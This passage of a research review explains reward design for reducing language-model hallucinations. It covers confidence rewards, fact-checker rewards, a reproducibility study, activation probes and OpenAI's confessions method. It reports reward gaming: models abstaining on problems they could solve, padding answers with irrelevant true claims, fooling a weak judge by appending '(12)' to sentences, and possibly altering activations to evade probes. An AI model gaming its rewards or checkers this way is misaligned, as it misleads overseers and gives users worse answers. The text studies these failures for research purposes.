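| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model lost the largest share of its accuracy on hard questions, where giving up improves its reward the most. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled penalty and the logarithmic one reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. With either of the other two rewards, the same model got about half of the easy problems right. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

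That reply is honest, and a developer would want it when the model can't answer the question. But the model also gave it on problems it could have learned to solve. The model may have started out right less than half the time. Giving up would then have scored better than trying, and the model would have stopped making the attempts it needed to improve. On an easier mathematics set, the doubled penalty barely changed accuracy.

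Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe from this, and their proof connects stated confidence to the threshold rule. A model that states 70% is in effect answering at every threshold below 70% and abstaining at every threshold above it. If we weight the points it would earn at each threshold t by 2(1 − t) and add them up, a right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², which are the RLCR scores. Other sets of weights also give safe rewards, as long as no weight is negative and the total for a right answer is finite.

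### Setting the threshold in the prompt

A person asking about a drug dose may want an answer only if the model is 95% sure, while someone playing a quiz may welcome a guess. TruthRL builds one confidence threshold into the model. Kalai and colleagues suggest writing the threshold into the question instead, so that one model can serve both people.

An earlier attempt to train a model this way, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed. The model gave about as many wrong answers at a high threshold as at a low one. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales scores. It subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Take a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions.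 A wrong answer scores −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. After both steps, the wrong answers score −1 and the abstentions +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. Most groups contained only one or two distinct scores, so the threshold rarely affected training.

The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so without the division, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore shrinks all the scores for high thresholds. With the full reduction, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. Answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above t, because all three scores are multiplied by the same number. Training starts with the original scores and gradually moves to the smaller ones.

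Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% across eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% threshold.

The method works least well on factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of the short factual questions described earlier, a larger model with 30 billion parameters missed its targets by 37 points on average, as did a model trained only on right answers. RLEC abstained more on these questions, which more than halved its net loss under the threshold rule, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. The training questions were mathematics problems and questions about supplied paragraphs, so the model may have had little practice at judging whether it remembered a fact.

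### Long answers without an answer key

A biography may contain 30 claims, and no answer key lists every true thing a model could say about a person. Developers therefore use software to check the claims one by one and turn the results into a reward.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, describe one such system, RLFH. (This is a different team from the one that studied persuasive errors.) It works in four steps:

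1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into separate claims.
2. A search tool retrieves passages from Wikipedia for each claim.
3. The language model labels the claim as correct, hedged but correct, unclear, hedged but wrong, or wrong, and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5.
4. The system converts these labels into points and attaches them to the place in the answer where the claim ends.

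The last step addresses Schulman's worry about one wrong line among a hundred correct ones by penalizing the wrong line itself. A single rating for the whole answer would raise or lower the likelihood of its true and false claims together.

RLFH raised the share of correct claims in biographies written by Vicuna, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 35% to 47%. The share of requests the model answered fell from 83% to 69%. On questions similar to the training data, it fell from 91% to 65%. Part of this drop may not be real, because the scoring software identified refusals by their typical wording, and the trained model often expressed doubt while still giving information. Its answers to these questions contained more correct claims (about 13, up from 7) but also more wrong ones (about 8, up from 6).

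### How saying less raises the score

Many factuality rewards depend on precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. Suppose a model could write ten claims that each have a 95% chance of being true and ten that each have a 60% chance. If it writes all 20, its expected precision is 77.5%. If it leaves out the less certain ten, its expected precision rises to 95%, and a single claim that is almost certainly true would score even higher. If the reward instead adds 1 point for each true claim and subtracts 1 for each false one, each of the less certain claims adds 0.2 points on average, so the model gains by keeping them.

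Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw this shortening in their experiments at Meta, reported in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They were trying to improve reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 points higher than similar models without reasoning training. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning aimed mainly at mathematics and code.

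Rewarding the number of true claims as well as precision leads to a different exploit, in which the model adds true claims that don't answer the question. One early model, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article.

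Their final reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of claims the checker accepts, and T is the total number of claims. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer on the subject. The numbers λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Because of the logarithm, each additional accepted claim adds less than the one before. Going from 1 accepted claim to 2 adds about 0.41 to the logarithm, while going from 20 to 21 adds about 0.05.

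Chen and colleagues report that hallucination rates fell by an average of 23.1 points across six tests, while the number of true claims per answer rose by 23%. To make the training practical, they rebuilt an existing checker, VeriScore, to check an answer against Google results in under five seconds instead of about two minutes.

### Five methods tested again

Those results come from the team that designed the method. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent attempt to reproduce five such methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five.

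- **FLAME**, by Lin, Gao and colleagues, trains on the model's own answers, ranked by precision. The gain in biography accuracy reproduced. The claim that it cost nothing in helpfulness did not: the trained model won 38% of comparisons with an ordinary version, against a published 51%.
- **FactAlign** labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. The published model improved on its starting point, but a retrained version got worse. The retraining left out a set of general-purpose data, on which the gain seems to depend.
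- **KnowRL** gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The published behaviour mostly reproduced. However, the released model abstained on most SimpleQA questions, and its score improved partly because the measure left abstentions out.
- **FactGRPO** raised precision by 1 to 3 points but reduced the number of true claims, whereas the original paper reported large gains in both. The repeat used a tenth of the original amount of training, so it doesn't show what the full method would achieve.
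- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows an answer and writes the estimate into the prompt. Its gains reproduced on two of four question sets and averaged 0.3 points instead of 1.2.

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and compared the resulting models on the same tests. The wrong answers in this table are what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions from the total.

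| Method | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Abstained | TruthfulQA: right | True claims per biography | Precision in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% |
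| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% |

No method gave a substantial improvement over the starting model. FAITH had the highest precision in biographies only because it learned from demonstrations that were short answers to quiz questions, and so replied to requests for biographies with a word or so. FactGRPO made a small but statistically significant gain on one measure, which combines precision with the number of relevant true claims in biographies.

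FactGRPO also gave more than three times as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as the starting model. Its reward gives no credit for abstaining. Leaving aside the judge's comparison and the bonus for detail, an answer scores 0.5 if it has one accepted claim and 0 if it has one rejected claim or no claims, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. But the reinforcement stage may not have caused most of the change, because it changed accuracy on the short questions by less than one point. The demonstrations used before that stage have a similar bias. For each one, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept the most precise, and an answer with no claims has no true claims to count toward precision.

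True but irrelevant claims were also common, appearing in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and in up to 46% of those from the other methods that produced long biographies. FactGRPO's reward rose as a biography included more of these claims, even though part of the reward is meant to prevent this. When Amatya and colleagues scored every method's answers with every method's reward, the starting model's answers scored higher than FLAME's own on the FLAME reward.

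The choice of training algorithm made little difference. Methods that trained on fresh answers did no better than those that trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and for all five methods, the final stage of training changed little after the demonstrations.

The study used one small model, trained each method once and updated only a small set of added parameters. Some of the original code and data were unavailable, and only one of the five original teams had replied to questions about discrepancies. The methods might do better at full scale, but a developer can't assume that a published gain will carry over to another model.

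### When the fact-checker is wrong

Software that rewards claims also makes mistakes, and the model trains on them just as it trains on a rater's mistakes. In the reproducibility study, two people judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. If the two people agreed equally often on both kinds, VeriScore rejected about 27% of the supported claims and accepted about 4% of the unsupported ones. In the notation used for raters, c is 0.73 and m is 0.04. With 1 point for an accepted claim and −1 for a rejected one, including a claim should raise the expected score whenever the claim has more than a 50% chance of being true, but with this checker it does so only above 66%. The model would learn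 to leave out some claims that are probably true, especially ones that a web search doesn't easily confirm.

The verdict also depends on which sources the checker uses. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the open web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. In Niwa and colleagues' Japanese collection, professional annotators could not tell from the web pages they had whether 29% of the claims were true. A checker that treats such claims as false will penalise many true claims.

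The weakness Niwa and colleagues found in judging claims that directly answer the question also matters for rewards. Given the relevant web page, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 67% of these claims and 77% of supporting details. A reward that counts every claim equally would hide this gap, because supporting details outnumbered direct answers by about five to two.

Developers usually choose a checker by its score on a benchmark, and the benchmarks contain errors too. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 sets of fact-checking questions and found that about 7% had the wrong label and another 9% were ambiguous. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, ranked second of nine models before the researchers cleaned the data and fifth afterwards.

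Seo and colleagues point out that the same checkers serve as reward models, and that running a very large model on every claim in training costs too much. This makes small checkers attractive, but the small checker MiniCheck did much worse than the best large model on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Extra training on artificial examples of such claims improved a small checker considerably.

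### Wrong answers and abstentions in commercial models

Most of these experiments used small open models, so they don't show how commercial developers set their rewards. In the OpenAI figures quoted earlier, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini and almost as many right ones. This suggests that a commercial model can give far fewer wrong answers while losing few right ones, but the two models, both from 2025, differ in too many ways to conclude that a new reward caused the change.

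The more recent comparison by Şenol and colleagues gives each model a combined score, so two models with the same score could make very different numbers of errors. Accuracy on attempted questions can also mislead. In the reproducibility study, FLAME raised this accuracy on SimpleQA from 18.1% to 21.5% by declining more questions, although it got slightly fewer right. Readers need the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same questions to tell whether a model has stopped guessing.

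## Can a model's own estimate of what it knows correct the feedback?

The rewards in the last section all relied on something outside the model, such as an answer key or a web search. But a model may also contain information about whether it is guessing. Someone who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times could see that the answers disagreed without knowing the correct date. A developer can compare repeated answers, ask the model how sure it is, or examine the numbers inside the model as it answers. If these signals are accurate, the developer could use them to lower the score of a guess that a rater would have approved.

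### Asking the model how sure it is

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. Larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. Results on open-ended questions were encouraging, and they improved when the model could see many of its own attempts before judging one.

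The team also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. The predicted probabilities rose, as they should, when the researchers supplied relevant text or a hint. But this ability transferred only partly to new kinds of task, where the probabilities were less well calibrated.

A stated confidence can also refer to the wrong thing. Şenol and colleagues told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no factual answer. The models did so in 7% to 80% of their abstentions, depending on the model. Some often gave values such as 0.95 instead, which may have referred to confidence in the decision to abstain. RLCR avoids some of this trouble by training the stated number against known answers, but then the developer needs an answer key again.

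### When ten answers disagree

Suppose a developer asks a model ten times for the month of Kalai's birth. It answers July four times, October three times, March twice and January once. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of the largest group, which is 40%. Another is entropy, which takes all the groups into account:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. Entropy and the largest share don't always rank questions the same way. If five answers are July and five are October, the largest share is 50% and the entropy is 0.69. If five answers are July and the other five are all different months, the largest share is still 50%, but the entropy is 1.50.

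Neither measure depends on which month is right. If the correct answer is October, the model is right 30% of the time and its most common answer is wrong. Ten samples are also too few to measure a very small probability. Even if the model gave ten different birthdays, the largest group would have a 10% share, while a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

### Choosing which questions to label "I don't know"

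In the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues, "I don't know" answers helped only when the researchers matched them to unfamiliar questions. A developer can use repeated answers to find those questions. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, compared this with using an answer key. (This is a different team from the one behind CalibraRL.)

In the version with the answer key, the researchers asked the model each training question once, then fine-tuned it on the right answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In the version without the key, they drew ten answers to each question from the model, ranked the questions by the entropy of those answers, and added "I am unsure" to the more uncertain half. The right answers used for fine-tuning still came from the dataset.

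So whether the birthday question above would count as unsure depends on the other questions in the set. If a model knew 90% of the training questions, it would know at least 80% of those marked "unsure".

The team measured how well each trained model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, labels based on entropy, a measure of the model's disagreement with itself, gave a better ranking than labels from an answer key in all six comparisons. On MMLU they did so in only two of six. Entropy can evidently replace an answer key for this purpose on some kinds of questions but not others.

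In another version, Zhang and colleagues again used the answer key, this time replacing the answers to missed questions with phrases such as "It is not known". The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The shares are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and answer rate.

| Test questions | Ordinary: right | Wrong | With "I don't know": right | Wrong | Abstained |
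|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects as training | 66.5% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| ParaRel, other subjects | 41.8% | 58.2% | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MMLU, same subjects as training | 43.0% | 57.0% | 24.4% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| MMLU, other subjects | 51.2% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 15.8% | 51.7% |

In the first row, accuracy on the ParaRel questions that the model chose to answer rose to 87%, but the model lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. If a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, the two models score almost the same in that row. The result was much better in the second row, where wrong answers fell by 51 points and right answers by 19.

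Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, made finer use of repeated answers by drawing ten for each training question and counting how many matched the answer key. If October is correct, the count for the birthday question is three. Their simplest method treats a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, so it would train the model to answer "October" without hedging. A second method adds wording that reflects the count, such as "I'm about 30% confident". A third keeps the three right answers as training examples and replaces each of the seven wrong ones with "I don't know".

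The methods were tested on trivia questions with Llama 2 Chat 13B, which had already gone through RLHF. The simplest method led the model to decline 48% of the questions it couldn't answer and 10% of those it had previously got right. The third method raised these figures to 68% and 16%, and accuracy fell from 74% to 69%. On a different set of factual questions, the third method led the model to decline 24% of those it had previously got right.

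The finer labels made the most difference on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, whose answers the model could not have learned. The model declined to answer 34% of them after training with the simplest method and 86% after training with the third. Yang and colleagues trained another version on the right answer to every question, and it declined none of the 1,000. That version's accuracy on questions the original model reliably answered fell from 100% to 88%, which fits Schulman's argument about demonstrations.

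These methods teach abstention through demonstrations, so they don't change what raters reward. If raters rarely approve of abstentions, a later round of RLHF could undo this training.

### Ranking answers by the model's confidence

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) replaced human raters with scores based on a model's own answers. The researchers had a model write several biographies of the same person, and GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims and turned each claim into a question. The seven-billion-parameter Llama 1 answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers became the claim's score. In each pair of biographies, the one with the higher average score counted as better. The researchers then trained the model that wrote the biographies directly on these comparisons, using the method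 of Rafailov and colleagues.

GPT-3.5 had to write unambiguous questions. A model might answer "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" with "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would make its confidence about the instrument look lower than it is.

The score also measures how consistently the model answers a question, which is slightly different from whether the claim is true. If the 20 answers about someone's birth month split in the same proportions as the ten above, the claim scores 0.4 whether the biography says July or January. The procedure therefore favours biographies that raise questions the model answers consistently, and it can miss a claim that contradicts the model's usual answer.

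For comparison, the team ranked the same kind of answers by checking each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the average number of right and wrong facts per answer.

| Model and task | Before ranking: right / wrong | Ranked by confidence: right / wrong | Ranked by Wikipedia: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.6 / 2.9 | 14.8 / 3.8 |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 / 6.3 | 12.3 / 6.9 | 10.9 / 4.5 |
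| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.3 / 2.1 | 17.1 / 2.0 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 / 6.8 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 |

Ranking answers by the model's own confidence removed three quarters of the false claims from Llama 1's biographies, along with almost a quarter of the true ones. On medical questions, the same model made more false claims than before. Ranking answers using Wikipedia led to more true claims and fewer false ones in all four cases. The comparison somewhat favours Wikipedia, because the software that ranked answers using Wikipedia also counted the true and false claims at the end. But people who checked Llama 1's biographies also found that the Wikipedia ranking raised the share of true claims from 58% to 85%.

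Confidence ranking also helped a model already trained with RLHF. Wrong facts in Llama 2 Chat's biographies fell from 6.4 to 4.8, and right facts rose from 19.0 to 20.9. Its medical answers barely changed.

If a developer rewarded agreement between a model's answers during training, the model could earn full reward without being accurate, for example by always giving 1 January as a person's birthday. Tian and colleagues avoided this by always drawing the 20 answers from the original Llama 1, which the training did not change.

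*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained an image question-answering model to state its confidence. It used agreement among five answers only to help set the first confidence targets, then based the later reward on correct answers. On one test, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.09, compared with 0.27 for similar training without a calibration reward, but much of that improvement may have come from the correct answers.

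### Reading the activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the probability that a claim is false. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes as a source of reward for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or hallucinated. The probes were trained on these labels and then needed no searches. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma was prompted to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and the score became part of the reward.

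The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from better ordinary answers after training. Another 35 came from the effect of inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and the other 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depended on running the probes whenever someone asked a question. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, so the 10 points did not come from saying less.

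The probes were also more useful than Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 for choosing among responses. When the team generated 256 possible responses to each flagged claim, those chosen using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen using the ratings. Gemma's activations evidently held information about accuracy that its ratings didn't reflect.

But the probes caught only 56% of hallucinated claims, and about 15% of the claims they flagged were supported. Gemini labelled the training data and also judged the results, so the test would not reveal mistakes that Gemini made in both steps.

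A model might also learn to change its activations so that false claims no longer trigger the probe. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues computed the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. They found no sign of evasion in 360 training steps, but think it could still appear with more training. Developers have a financial reason to take that risk, because computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything with web searches.

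### Confessions

Another approach is to leave the answer's reward unchanged and ask the model for a separate report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write such a report, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and admitting a fault never lowers the answer's reward.

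*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the incentive to confess honestly with a programming task. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the checker, cheating earns more reward on the main task. If lying in the confession also works half the time, but an honest confession convinces its judge more often than that, honesty earns more reward in the confession. Honest admissions should be easy to confirm, because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated.

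In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became less accurate at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate and by the end reported nearly all such failures.

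Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because that figure includes cases where the model behaved well, the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. It would be about 9% if the model had misbehaved in half the cases. The tests covered cheating and ignored instructions as well as hallucination, so 4.4% isn't the rate of undetected false statements.

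Most of the missed cases occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. Confessions are therefore of limited use against false facts. A model that has guessed Kalai's birthday could report its uncertainty, but a model that has learned the wrong date would have no uncertainty to report. A judge can check an admitted fault by looking at what the report identifies, but a report of no faults may be as hard to check as the answer itself. Barak and colleagues add that a confession may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

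A follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it was much more likely after training to state that it had failed to follow an instruction, though the rate appeared to fall on one of the tests. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

Confessions reveal bad answers but don't lower their reward. If a developer used them to lower the reward, a model would lose reward by admitting a guess, so it would have less incentive to be honest. Confessions are therefore more useful for warning people than for correcting a thumbs-up.

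### False beliefs that look like knowledge

A model that learned from its training text that coughing can stop a heart attack may repeat the claim in ten answers out of ten. The answers then agree perfectly, so their entropy is zero, and the model may well rate the claim as true when asked. Yang and colleagues assumed that wrong answers to general trivia questions are more often made up than learned, but noted that this may not hold for TruthfulQA.

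Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 wrong answers are guesses and 30 are misconceptions that it repeats every time. If checking whether its repeated answers agree catches 90% of the guesses, 7 guesses and all 30 misconceptions remain. Raters who approve 60% of wrong answers of either kind would approve about 22 of these 37. But the model learned its misconceptions from text that people wrote, so raters may share them. If raters approve 90% of the misconceptions and still 60% of the guesses, they approve about 31. The agreement check is therefore a much better complement to raters on obscure birthdays than on popular myths.

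### What preference training does to the estimate

RLHF can make a model overconfident, and the same effect would inflate agreement among its answers. For example, if a reward model scores July one point above the other months, training at β = 0.5 raises July's share of the answers about Kalai's birth month from 40% to 83%. A developer who wants to use agreement should measure it on the model as it was before RLHF.

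Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, tested whether preference training affects a model's ability to find its own errors. Llama 3.1 8B answered school mathematics problems, then checked each answer and marked it PASS or FAIL. The researchers trained one version to prefer correct solutions and another to prefer correct verdicts. The last column of the table is calculated from the rates they report.

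| Training | Correct answers | Own errors flagged | Correct answers wrongly flagged | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 51% |
| Preferring correct solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% | 40% |
| Preferring correct verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% | 68% |

Both kinds of training made the model miss more of its own errors. Training on solutions also made its warnings less reliable. After training on verdicts, the model gave fewer warnings, but they were more reliable because far fewer were false alarms.

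These percentages come from small samples. The original model flagged 40 of 59 errors, and the one trained on solutions flagged 21 of 47, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 42 percentage points. Part of the fall may have occurred because training removed the errors that were easiest to spot. But even if the original model had flagged all 12 errors that disappeared, and nothing else had changed, the trained model would still have flagged about 60% of the remaining 47.

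Nikazad and Ramanujan labelled their pairs by correctness rather than human approval, so the fall can't be due to raters approving confident mistakes. The study doesn't show whether training on human approval would do more or less damage. It covers one small model and one kind of problem, but it suggests that developers should retest a model's self-checking after preference training, even when every label is correct.

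### How well recent models recognise what they don't know

Şenol and colleagues collected answers from their 14 models in August 2026, with web search and step-by-step reasoning turned off. The questions were meant to be beyond each model's knowledge. The table shows each part of the combined score for six of the models. The calibration gap compares stated confidence with accuracy on unhedged answers.

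| Model | Abstained or hedged | False answer without a hedge | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 0.42 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 65% | 0.70 |

Software sorted the answers into these categories. A check by human coders suggested that the software exaggerates the differences between models, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

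Models that did well on questions about invented things also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, but they were not clearly better at detecting that a supplied document lacked a detail. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked first of the 14 models on the document questions but tenth on invented things. Fourteen models are too few to show that these are separate abilities, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model able to detect missing details in a document can also detect what is missing from its own memory.

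A better estimate also doesn't guarantee a more cautious answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-smallest calibration gap of the 14 models, yet it answered nearly two thirds of the questions falsely and without hedging.
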